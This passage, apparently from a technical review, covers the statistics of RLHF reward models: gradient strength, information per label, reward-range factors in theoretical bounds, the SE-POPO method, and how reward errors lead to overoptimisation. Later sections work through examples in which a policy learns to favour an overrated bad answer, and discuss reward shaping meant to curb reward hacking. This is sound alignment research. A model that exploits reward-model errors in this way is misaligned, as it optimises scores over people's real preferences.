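The full gradient on the weights of a linear model is this force multiplied by z, so pairs with similar features move the weights less even when the model ranks them wrongly. Xie, Bai and colleagues measured this effect in language-model reward models (*When Distance Distracts*, 2025). Among pairs with nearly the same predicted gap, the gradient grew with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. On the RewardBench benchmark, reasoning pairs, many of which differ by a single decisive mistake, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

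The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, measured relative to a running average of such distances. Across two base models and two training datasets, NormBT raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by 3 to 8 percentage points and average accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

This result can be reconciled with the Fisher formula, which assigns little information to a pair with a small z. The formula treats the features as fixed, whereas training a whole language model changes them. Two code solutions may have nearly the same representation only because the model has not yet learned to detect a bug in one of them, and a label on the pair can help it learn to. Fisher information calculated from the final layer therefore probably understates the value of such pairs. The same reweighting also increases the influence of wrong labels on them.

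### One-sided preferences and infinite gaps

When every label on a pair favours the same response, no finite reward gap Δ fits best. Each label contributes a gradient σ(−Δ) that increases the gap. This gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, and there are no opposing labels to offset it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this can happen by chance even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response, five labels will all favour it about a third of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Shared features do not necessarily prevent the problem. A linear model with more features than labelled pairs can usually fit every label, right or wrong, and scaling up its weights then lowers the loss further.

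In practice, training stops before the gap gets very large. When gradient descent acts on a single gap in small steps, the learning rates summed over all steps must reach about 150 for a gap of 5 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Stopping early is therefore a form of regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its data exactly.

A more explicit form adds a penalty on large values to the loss. With a penalty of (λ/2)·Δ² on a single gap, the best-fitting gap for unanimous labels solves λΔ = σ(−Δ), which gives 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. This estimate depends on the penalty, not on how strongly people prefer the winner. On a pair where 73% of labels favour one response, the stronger penalty lowers the estimate only from 1 to 0.95. Christiano and colleagues penalised the squared size of the network's weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out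 comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a softer target. A target of 95% preference, for example, caps the best-fitting reward gap at 2.9. In Xie and colleagues' tests on one training dataset, smoothing lowered average RewardBench accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0% with one base model and from 75.2% to 74.4% with the other.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that regularisation is one reason standard RLHF may be more robust than DPO. An underfitted reward model assigns finite reward gaps, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Their alternative, IPO, maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log odds. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the log odds between two responses can move at most 1/β from their value under the reference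 policy. The drawback is that IPO barely distinguishes a 99% preference from a 99.99% one.

### Information under other links

For a general link function g, the same derivation gives a pull of g′(Δ)·(c − g(Δ))/(g(Δ)(1 − g(Δ))) on the gap. Averaging its square gives the information in one label:

g′(Δ)² / (g(Δ)(1 − g(Δ))).

The numerator measures how fast the preference probability changes with the gap, and the denominator is the variance of the label. For the sigmoid, g′ equals g(1 − g), so the formula reduces to σ′(Δ).

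The table shows how many labels it takes to measure a gap with a standard error of 0.25. The probit again has the same slope as the sigmoid at a gap of 0, and the linear link again covers a reward range of 10.

| Reward gap | Sigmoid | Probit | Linear | Sigmoid with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 1,600 | 79 |
| 2 | 152 | 116 | 1,500 | 240 |
| 4 | 906 | 830 | 1,300 | 3,900 |
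| 6 | 6,500 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 160,000 |

Under the linear link, one-sided pairs are the most informative, because the slope stays constant while the labels become less random. At a gap of 4, the probit needs slightly fewer labels than the sigmoid, because its less random labels more than offset its smaller slope. By a gap of 6, its slope is so small that it needs nearly five times as many labels as the sigmoid.

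Random answers hurt the measurement of large gaps most. At a gap of 6, about 2.5 labels in 1,000 would go to the lower-reward response under the plain sigmoid. If 10% of answers are random, they add about 50 more, regardless of the size of the gap. The sigmoid's slope keeps shrinking as the gap grows, but the variance of the labels levels off. Each extra unit of gap therefore divides the information by about 7.4, compared with 2.7 under the plain sigmoid.

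The order of two responses is much easier to recover from such labels. Random answers reduce how far the better response's win rate exceeds one half by 10% at every reward gap, so the two-standard-error test needs about 23% more labels. At a gap of 1, it needs 23 labels instead of 19.

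## Large reward ranges and the choice of comparison response

The sigmoid's slope varies from pair to pair, but a guarantee has to cover every pair that might come up. Theorists therefore often describe the whole curve by its flattest relevant point. They write κ for the largest value of 1/σ′(Δ) over the reward gaps that can occur. The inverse slope

1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

grows with the size of the gap, so κ equals 2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max), where the reward range R_max is the largest possible gap between two responses. It is about 57 for a range of 4 and 22,000 for a range of 10. One terrible response is enough to make κ large, even if all the other responses are close in reward.

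### How κ enters the guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a linear reward model with d features, fitted by maximum likelihood to n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the reward gap over the labelled pairs is at most

C · κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

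leaving out a regularisation term. C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Their bound on the trained policy's loss multiplies the same expression by a measure of how well the data cover good responses. (Their result for pairs puts only half the largest possible gap in the exponent of κ. A later theorem in the paper, which includes pairs as a special case, uses the full gap.)

Because κ multiplies the error, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows with κ², which is about 3,200 for a reward range of 4 and 490 million for a range of 10.

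The κ² factor is too pessimistic. It comes from assuming that every pair sits on the flattest part of the sigmoid and that every label is as noisy as a coin flip, but repeated labels for a pair on that part of the sigmoid almost always agree. By the Fisher information formula, the number of labels needed to measure a gap of size R_max is proportional to κ rather than κ², which is still exponential in the reward range. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the policy's loss, but it does not include κ, so their claim of optimality holds only if the reward range is treated as fixed.

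Methods that collect labels during policy training have the same difficulty, because their analyses also convert preference errors to reward errors, which can multiply the error by up to κ. The 2024 paper that introduced XPO, a method that rewards exploration, conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable.

A weak KL penalty can also produce exponential factors. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which an exploration method assigns one response a probability of at most e^(−r_max/β), where r_max is the size of the rewards. The method probably does not try that response for an exponentially long time, and its policy stays poor throughout. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, e^(r_max/β) is about 22,000, although the sigmoid is far from flat. The regret bound in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) has a factor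 of e^(2η), where η plays the role of 1/β. A better choice of comparison response might not remove these factors.

### What logistic-bandit theory achieved

In a logistic bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a success or a failure. An action with features x succeeds with probability σ(w·x), where the weights w are unknown. A typical application is choosing advertisements and watching for clicks. The learner's regret is the expected number of successes it loses by not always picking the best action.

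Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, point out that κ is large in ordinary applications. If one viewer in a thousand clicks, κ is about 1,000. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026), in *Enjoying Non-Linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, trace how the bounds improved from the algorithm of Filippi and colleagues (2010) to those of Faury and colleagues (2020) and Abeille and colleagues (2021). The table leaves out constants and logarithms. κ* is the inverse slope at the best action. The last column assumes 10 features, κ = κ* = 1,000 and 100 million rounds.

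| Year | Regret after T rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | dκ√T | 100 million |
| 2020 | d√T + κd² | 200,000 |
| 2021 | d√(T/κ*) + κd² | 103,000 |

The 2010 bound is useless here because it exceeds the maximum possible loss of one success per round. In the 2020 bound, κ affects only an initial loss that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. In the 2021 analysis, a flat curve at the best action is an advantage.

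Faury and colleagues explain that saturation of the sigmoid makes the weights hard to learn but also makes errors in them harmless, because they barely change the success probability. Suppose a learner observes one action 10,000 times. If the true score w·x is 0, the standard error is 0.02 for the score and 0.005 for the probability. If the true score is 6, the standard error is ten times larger for the score (0.20) and ten times smaller for the probability (0.0005).

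This is good news for an advertiser, who wants clicks. It doesn't help policy training, which uses the reward before the sigmoid.

The same limitation applies to results about a single final choice, which is closer to how developers use reward models. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, let the learner experiment freely for T rounds and judge only the action it recommends at the end. They prove that the best achievable worst-case loss, again measured as a difference in success probability, is of order d/√(κ*T), up to logarithms. In the hard cases they construct for the lower bound, all actions have large and nearly equal scores, and the difference in score between the best action and the recommended one is of order d·√(κ*/T). Multiplying κ* by 100 therefore divides the loss in probability by 10 and multiplies the loss in reward by 10.

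A logistic bandit's success probability σ(w·x) equals the probability that people prefer x to a fixed alternative with a reward of 0, so good actions are always on the flat part of the curve. In preference learning, whoever collects the preferences can change the alternative. Liu and colleagues found a similar option within the bandit setting, where adding low-reward but informative actions greatly reduced the number of rounds needed to find a good recommendation.

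### Discarding poor options first

Kayal and colleagues use this freedom. Their algorithm searches for the best option in a large set by collecting comparisons in rounds. Within a round, it always compares the two remaining options between which the preference is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it discards every option that is unlikely to be the best.

The first round uses about √T of the T comparisons in the budget. If T is large enough, the preference probability between any two surviving options is between 25% and 75%. The inverse slope in that range is at most 16/3, so the algorithm uses 6 in place of κ from then on. The resulting regret bound has the same order as when the learner receives noisy numerical rewards.

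This result also measures loss as a probability, but uses the probability that people prefer the best option to the chosen one, minus one half. The sigmoid is steep where this loss is small, so a small loss implies a small reward gap. For example, a loss of 0.1 means that people prefer the best option 60% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.41.

The guarantee holds only if the budget T is large enough, and the paper specifies the minimum through an inequality that contains κ. For large κ, this inequality requires a first round of order κ² comparisons and hence a total budget of order κ⁴. When rewards run from −5 to 5, the total is more than 10^17 comparisons, so the guarantee has no practical meaning for that range.

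The algorithm may work well before its guarantee applies. In the paper's experiments, it had lower regret than an earlier algorithm, MaxMinLCB, on artificial functions and on restaurant ratings from Yelp. Those ratings run from 1 to 5, so if they are used directly as rewards, κ is only about 57. The Yelp experiment doesn't test the extreme ranges that motivate the theory.

### Why a weak comparison response hides differences

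In the earlier example, a prompt has a bad answer worth 0 and two good ones worth 6 and 7. If developers compare each good answer only with the bad one, the win rates are 99.75% and 99.91%, and this difference of 0.16 percentage points is the only evidence about which good answer is better. The difference reaches two standard errors only after about 5,500 labels on each pair. Comparing the good answers with each other takes only 19 labels to meet the same standard.

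The next table repeats the calculation for stronger comparison responses. The last column assumes that people answer 10% of questions at random.

| Comparison response | Win rate of answer worth 6 | Win rate of answer worth 7 | Total labels | Total labels with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | 99.75% | 99.91% | 11,000 | 400,000 |
| Reward 2 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1,500 | 8,900 |
| Reward 4 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 230 | 420 |
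| The other good answer | 27% | 73% | 19 | 23 |

If the good answers were worth 8 and 9 and labellers never answered at random, comparing each good answer with the bad one would take about 82,000 labels, but comparing the two good answers directly would still take 19. Random answers add the most labels to the comparison with the bad answer, so the choice of comparison response probably matters even more with human labellers than the plain Bradley–Terry model implies.

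A comparison response can also be too strong. Answers worth 0 and 1 win 0.09% and 0.25% of the time against one worth 7. The labels show that both are poor but give almost no information about which is better. A policy that produces only poor answers would learn little from such comparisons about how to improve gradually.

Chen and colleagues apply this reasoning to online RLHF. Several earlier methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. As training proceeds, the current policy's responses win almost every time, even when better ones are available, so the labels no longer indicate how to improve the policy.

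### How SE-POPO raises the standard of comparison

SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization) is a method for avoiding exponential dependence on the reward range. It repeats a simpler procedure, POPO, about R_max times. In each run, a fixed policy called the sampler supplies the comparison responses.

1. The current policy generates a candidate response, and the sampler generates a comparison response to the same prompt.
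2. A labeller chooses between them.
3. POPO updates the policy to fit all the labels so far, using the DPO loss plus a bonus for exploration.
4. After T updates, POPO returns a random mixture of the policies it has produced, and this mixture becomes the sampler for the next run.

The first sampler is the reference policy.

Earlier methods such as XPO base their bonus on estimated reward, which encourages the policy to try responses that might be very good. POPO's bonus is the predicted rate at which the policy's responses beat the sampler's. Raising the estimated reward of an untested response from 10 to 20 adds 10 to a reward-based bonus, but it adds less than 0.00005 to the predicted win rate against a comparison response with a reward of 0. POPO's bonus therefore encourages exploration only where it might noticeably change the win rate.

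Chen and colleagues first bound the gap between POPO's win rate against the sampler and the best policy's. Summed over T updates, this gap is at most of order √(dT), up to logarithms and a term for the KL penalty, and the bound does not contain R_max. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same measure of performance.

A small shortfall in win rate is not enough, because it can hide a large loss of reward. The central lemma gives a condition under which it cannot. Let y* be the best response, y the candidate and y′ the comparison response. If the candidate's reward is at most 1 higher than the comparison's, then

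r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

Under this condition, the candidate wins at most 73% of the time, which the proof rounds up to 75%. There are three cases.

- If the best response wins more than 80% of the time, the shortfall is at least 0.05. The loss of reward cannot exceed R_max, which is 20 · R_max · 0.05.
- If the candidate wins less than 45% of the time, the shortfall is again at least 0.05, because the best response wins at least half the time. The same bound follows.
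- Otherwise, both responses' gaps to the comparison lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The sigmoid's slope is at least 0.149 there, so the loss of reward is at most 6.7 times the shortfall.

In the example with rewards of 0, 6 and 7, choosing the answer worth 6 instead of the one worth 7 loses 1 unit of reward. If the comparison response is the answer worth 0, the shortfall in win rate is 0.0016, so the loss is 640 times the shortfall. The lemma does not apply in this case because the chosen answer's reward is 6 higher than the comparison's. If the comparison response is instead the answer worth 6, the shortfall is 0.23 and the loss is 4.3 times the shortfall.

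Finding a good sampler in a single run of POPO could take exponentially many labels, because the reference policy may be almost R_max worse than the best policy. But even a weak sampler can lead to a better one. If the best response beats the sampler's response nearly every time, a policy that wins almost as often must also have a much higher reward than the sampler.

Suppose R_max is 10. In the proof, with high probability, the first run produces a sampler whose responses score within 9 of the best response, the second within 8, and so on until the ninth is within 1. No candidate can then score more than 1 above the comparison response, so the lemma applies to every candidate in the final run. Progress could be much faster. With rewards of 0, 6 and 7, one successful run would be enough to replace the bad answer with a good one.

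The result is a policy within ε of the best possible average reward after a number of labels of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ)/ε²,

up to further logarithms, where N is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Most of the seventh power comes from worst-case analysis. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max to the loss, adding up failures over R_max runs contributes another, and assuming that each failure loses the maximum reward contributes a third. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, these three factors become six in the number of labels required, and the number of runs adds the seventh.

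### How strong the guarantee is

An exponential eventually outgrows a polynomial, but here that may happen only at very large reward ranges. Ignoring constants, SE-POPO's R_max⁷ is larger than e^(R_max) for every range between about 1.2 and 21.5. A reward gap of 21.5 means that people prefer one response to the other with odds of about two billion to one, which no real set of labels could establish. SE-POPO's bound looks better against Zhu and colleagues' factor of κ², which grows like e^(2·R_max) and overtakes R_max⁷ at a range of about 6.6. At a range of 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, e^(R_max) is about 22,000 and e^(2·R_max) is about 490 million.

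The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that, under its assumptions, exponential growth is avoidable. It does not give a useful estimate of how many labels a developer needs.

One of those assumptions is a linear preference model. Chen and colleagues assume that the preference probability, rather than the reward, is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and the two responses. A linear reward passed through a sigmoid generally needs extra features to satisfy this, because they have to represent the sigmoid's curve. In the extreme, there could be one feature for every pair of responses, which would make d very large.

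An appendix drops the linear assumption and replaces d with a general measure of how hard the preference model is to learn. However, it does not show that this measure stays small when the model is an ordinary linear reward with a sigmoid. If the measure grew exponentially with the reward range, the bound would lose its advantage. I think this gap matters more than the seventh power, which a tighter proof might well reduce.

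The theorem also requires the KL penalty β to shrink faster than 1/√T, and the best policy to be within a bounded KL divergence of the reference policy. The reference policy must therefore already give the best response a reasonable probability. The paper's formula for the weight on the exploration bonus appears to be inverted. The formula makes the weight shrink in proportion to 1/√T, but the proof gives the stated bound only if the weight grows in proportion to √T.

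### Results with Llama-3-8B

Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B for three iterations, using a reward model in place of human labellers, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers, was 40.12% for SE-POPO, 38.23% for XPO and 36.10% for iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. The starting model scored 10.20%.

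These results do not test the repeated upgrading of a fixed sampler, because all three methods, as implemented, drew both responses from the current policy. The methods differed only in the bonus. The bonus weights for SE-POPO and XPO were chosen partly by their performance on AlpacaEval, which may have given both an advantage over DPO.

The paper describes public benchmarks as a poor guide to practice because their judge differs from the one used in training. When the training reward model judged answers to held-out prompts, the win rates were much closer together, at 73.33% for SE-POPO, 73.01% for XPO and 72.37% for DPO. The paper gives no error bars, and the 0.3-point difference between SE-POPO and XPO could easily be noise.

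A separate experiment bears more directly on the choice of comparison response. The authors ran iterative DPO in two ways, taking either both responses from the current policy or one from the current policy and one from the initial model. After three iterations, the win rates against the base model were similar, at 91.24% with both responses from the current policy and 89.44% with the mixed pairs. The average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table prints these two rewards the other way round. This contradicts its text, and its main results give −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current policy, so the entries are almost certainly swapped.)

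With that correction, the experiment fits the theory. Two policies beat a weak model about equally often, but the one trained on comparisons between its own responses had an average reward 2.6 higher. Saturation may not be the only reason. Replacing the initial model's responses with the current policy's also doubles the number of labelled responses that resemble the policy's current output, which could improve training even if the sigmoid never flattened. Separating the two explanations would require varying the strength of the comparison response while keeping the share of current-policy responses fixed.

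## How reward error becomes policy error

Training with a KL penalty of strength β gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model overrates a response by e, the policy's odds of choosing it over any correctly scored response are too high by a factor of exp(e/β). Suppose a reward model scores answers A and B at 8 and 5 when their true rewards are 6 and 7. It overstates A's reward relative to B's by 4, so a policy trained on those scores has odds of A over B that are about 55 times too high at β = 1 and about 3,000 times too high at β = 0.5.

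### Rare responses and weak penalties

The damage also depends on how likely the response was before training. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reward model badly overrates one of them.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad | 0.001 | 0 | 4 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.90 · e¹ ≈ 2.45 for the plain answer, 0.099 · e² ≈ 0.73 for the good one and 0.001 · e⁴ ≈ 0.055 for the bad one. The bad answer therefore gets 1.7% of the probability. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties. Its last column gives the true reward of a policy trained on correct scores.

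| β | Share of bad answer | Average score | Average true reward | True reward with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.95 | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 3.92 | 0.07 | 1.86 |

At β = 1 the error hardly matters, and training still improves the policy. At β = 0.25 the reward model's average score has more than tripled, while the true reward has fallen almost to zero. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) call this pattern overoptimisation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

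A response's rarity under the reference policy gives limited protection against reward error. The bad answer overtakes the good one when β falls below about 0.44, because exp(2/β) then exceeds 99, the ratio of their reference probabilities. Even a response a million times rarer than its rival needs a score advantage of only 13.8β to overtake it. An error on a rare response therefore matters little until optimisation is strong enough to make that response likely, and the error can then dominate the policy.

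Underrating a response usually does less harm than overrating one. If the reward model scored the bad answer correctly but gave the good one a score of 1, the policy at β = 0.25 would produce the good answer about 10% of the time, as it did before training. It would miss an improvement, but its true reward would stay at 1.10.

### When the loss grows with the square of the error

Theorists usually measure regret here in J, the penalised training objective with true rewards in place of learned ones. Write π* for the policy that maximises it. Its formula implies that r equals β·log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and substituting this into J gives

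J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

*PoEM* (2026) states this identity for any reward and policy. If the errors are small compared with β, the KL divergence is approximately the variance of the error over the policy's responses to a prompt, divided by 2β². Averaged over prompts, the loss is therefore about

Var(e) / (2β).

The loss depends on the square of the error because π* maximizes a smooth objective, and small movements away from a maximum lower the objective only to second order. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, and β is 1. Misjudging their reward gap by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.00125, and misjudging it by 0.2 lowers the objective by four times as much.

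Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove an upper bound that also holds for larger errors. The loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error, where the average runs over the responses of a policy trained on some mixture of the true and learned rewards. (The lemma also prints an exact formula that omits a factor between 0 and 1. For small errors this makes the stated loss twice the real one, but the upper bound is correct.)

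With n labels, squared reward error typically falls in proportion to 1/n, so the loss does too. The number of labels needed to reach a loss of ε is then proportional to 1/(βε), compared with 1/ε² in earlier analyses. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Zhao and colleagues show that no algorithm can beat the smaller of the two rates in the worst case. Their upper bound for preference labels also contains a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor again comes from the exponential in the sigmoid, and it does not appear in their lower bound.

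The advantage disappears when the penalty is weak. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies multi-step tasks where the rewards are known but the learner has to estimate where each action leads. The loss is roughly proportional to the error in the estimated values until that error falls below the penalty weight β, after which the loss is quadratic in the error. In simulations with sample size n, the loss fell first as 1/√n and then as 1/n, and the change came where the theory predicts.

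A small loss in the penalised objective can also accompany a larger change in true reward. If the reward model multiplies every reward by 1.1, the policy changes as if β had been divided by 1.1. The true reward rises, but the KL penalty rises by almost as much, so J barely changes. For developers who use the penalty only as a safeguard and want the highest true reward, Liu's calculation gives the slower 1/ε² rate again, because getting within ε of that reward requires a β of about the same size as ε or smaller.

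### The coverage condition

The quadratic formula fails in the three-answer example, where the error of 4 is many times larger than β. The formula predicts a loss of 0.0001 when evaluated at the ideal policy for β = 0.25, which almost never gives the bad answer, but the actual loss is 3.0. The fast rate therefore requires a guarantee that no response, even one that rarely appears in the labelled data, has an error much larger than β.

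Zhao and colleagues obtain this from a coverage condition. For any two candidate reward functions, they divide the squared difference at one response by the average squared difference over the reference policy's responses. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest value this ratio can take. For comparison data, they first remove any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. If D² is small, two reward functions that agree on typical responses cannot differ much on any response.

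If a reward model can score the three answers independently, D² is about 1,000, which is the inverse of the bad answer's reference probability. Shared features can make D² smaller, but for a linear reward model with d unrestricted weights, D² is at least d.

Zhao and colleagues' procedure first uses about D²/β² labels on the reference policy's responses, which brings every error below β. It then trains an intermediate policy and uses about 1/(βε) labels on that policy's responses. Both counts omit the same factors for the size of the model class and the reward range. With 4,096 features and β = 0.1, the first stage needs at least 410,000 labels before those factors, and the second needs 1,000 at ε = 0.01. The second stage's fast rate determines the total only when ε is below β/D², so for a large model the number of labels needed for coverage probably matters more.

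A pessimistic algorithm can learn from data with less coverage. Such an algorithm lowers each estimated reward by an amount that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that the data then only have to cover the best policy's responses, and that this weaker condition is also necessary. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) analyse a version for numerical ratings, in which true rewards run from 0 to 1 and a response that nobody has rated gets −1. An accidental high score therefore cannot make the policy favour an unrated response.

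Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy. In the three-answer example, it is 8.7 at β = 0.25, because the rarity of the bad answer no longer affects it. Ji and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. In these bounds, the loss falls as 1/n under a strong penalty and as 1/√n under a weak one.

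*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves the fast rate without pessimism by relying on the KL penalty, which limits how far any candidate policy's probabilities can move from the reference policy's. The limit is loose. Huang and colleagues give it as exp(R_max/β), and Ji and colleagues point out that the number of labels the greedy guarantee requires grows exponentially with 1/β.

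### Low training error and high regret

Developers usually fit and test a reward model on responses from earlier policies, but policy training uses its scores on the current policy's responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect of this distribution shift. The error in a policy's estimated value is at most

√(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error on the training distribution),

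where the χ² divergence measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the training distribution. The square root of 1 + χ² is the most by which the shift can amplify the training error.

If the training responses in the three-answer example come from the reference policy, the mean squared error is 0.001 × 4² = 0.016 and its square root is 0.13. The amplification factor is 1.2 at β = 1, 6.4 at β = 0.5 and 30 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25 the bound is 3.85, which is almost exactly how much the reward model overestimates the policy's value.

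Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the reward model correctly ranks 98.9% of pairs of different answers sampled from the reference policy. Yet a policy trained on it at β = 0.25 gives the bad answer 96% of the time.

Low training error cannot guarantee low regret when the penalty is fixed and rewards have no upper limit. A response with reference probability p needs to be overrated by only a little more than β·log(1/p) to receive most of the policy's probability. An error of that size adds about p·β²·log²(1/p) to the mean squared error, and this amount shrinks to zero as p does. Limiting rewards to a range of R_max helps, because responses much rarer than e^(−R_max/β) can then never receive most of the probability. With a range of 10 and β = 0.5, however, that threshold is about two in a billion, so the labelled data would almost certainly contain no responses near it.

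Distribution shift can also come from the prompts. Tang and colleagues bound the amplification of reward error by the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses, so a reward model trained on the wrong mix of prompts can fail even if the policy's way of answering hardly changes.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) accounts for the shift in the policy's responses when fitting the reward model. Its method retrains the reward model periodically during policy training and gives more weight to labelled responses that the current policy has made more likely. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting cannot help with responses that nobody labelled, and a label on a response that has become 1,000 times more likely would count as much as 1,000 labels.

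Huang and colleagues instead add the χ² divergence to the KL penalty. This reduces the maximum factor by which a response's probability can rise, from about exp(R_max/β) to about 1 + R_max/β. Their guarantee requires coverage only of the policy that developers want to match, but it still includes a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

In the three-answer example, the combined penalty at β = 0.25 reduces the bad answer's share from 96% to 1%, but also limits the good answer to 32%. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the good answer to 95% and the bad one to 5%, for a true reward of 1.90. With the KL penalty alone, the true reward doesn't exceed about 1.25 at any β. The χ² penalty works well here because the reference policy gives the bad answer much less often than the good one. It would offer little protection against an overrated answer that the reference policy gives often.

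### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real training approaches that end point gradually, and some errors have little effect along the way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. In their simplest setting, the log-weight of a response grows at the rate

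probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

At the start of training in the three-answer example, the average score is 1.10. The good answer's log-weight grows at a rate of 0.099 × 0.90 ≈ 0.089, and the bad answer's at 0.001 × 2.90 ≈ 0.003. The good answer therefore gains about 30 times faster, even though the bad one scores twice as high. A short training run could look healthy even at a penalty strength that would make the final policy terrible.

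Shang and colleagues use this rate to classify errors by their effect on the growth of true reward.

| Effect | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Wrong score below the policy's initial average | The response is not the best one, and similar responses do not pull it up |
| Benign | Wrong score on a response the initial policy rarely gives | Training is short enough |
| Beneficial | Low score for a mediocre response | The initial policy gives it more often than the best response |
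| Harmful | A bad response outscores the best one | Training can reach it |
| Harmful | Middling score for a bad response | The initial policy gives it more often than the best response |

Under the theorem, a reward error on a rare bad response is negligible only if the response's initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. The theorem therefore does not rule out the bad response eventually dominating the policy.

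Reward errors can help training when they lower the score of a mediocre but common response. Scored correctly, such a response can take up nearly all the probability before the policy has learned much about a better, rarer one. Progress then almost stops, because a policy that nearly always gives one response has a tiny gradient. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Training on these correct rewards stalled at the mediocre response, but when that response was wrongly scored −1, training moved directly to the best one.

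The theorem shows that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. If its initial probability is p, the time to reach it is at least of order p^(−14/13) with correct rewards and at most of order 1/p with the error. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks and is only about 3 when p is one in a million, ignoring constants. The analysis also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy without a KL penalty. The benefit is only in speed, because no error can help once the penalised objective is optimised exactly, where the loss β·KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative.

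Shang and colleagues tested the classification on four language models, training each with 13 reward models. They treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking mistakes when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure generally predicted the gain in true reward better than the usual one did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently improve the predictions, so errors on those responses do not seem to be the main reason that accuracy predicted so poorly in these runs.

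They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. But in some runs with an easy and a hard constraint, partial credit taught both and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Squashing the reward with a sigmoid

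Developers can limit the influence of extreme scores by passing them through a sigmoid during policy training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference as Reward (PAR). It replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy to the same prompt. In their main experiments they average this over ten reference responses. The result is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference one. It cannot exceed 1, however large the score.

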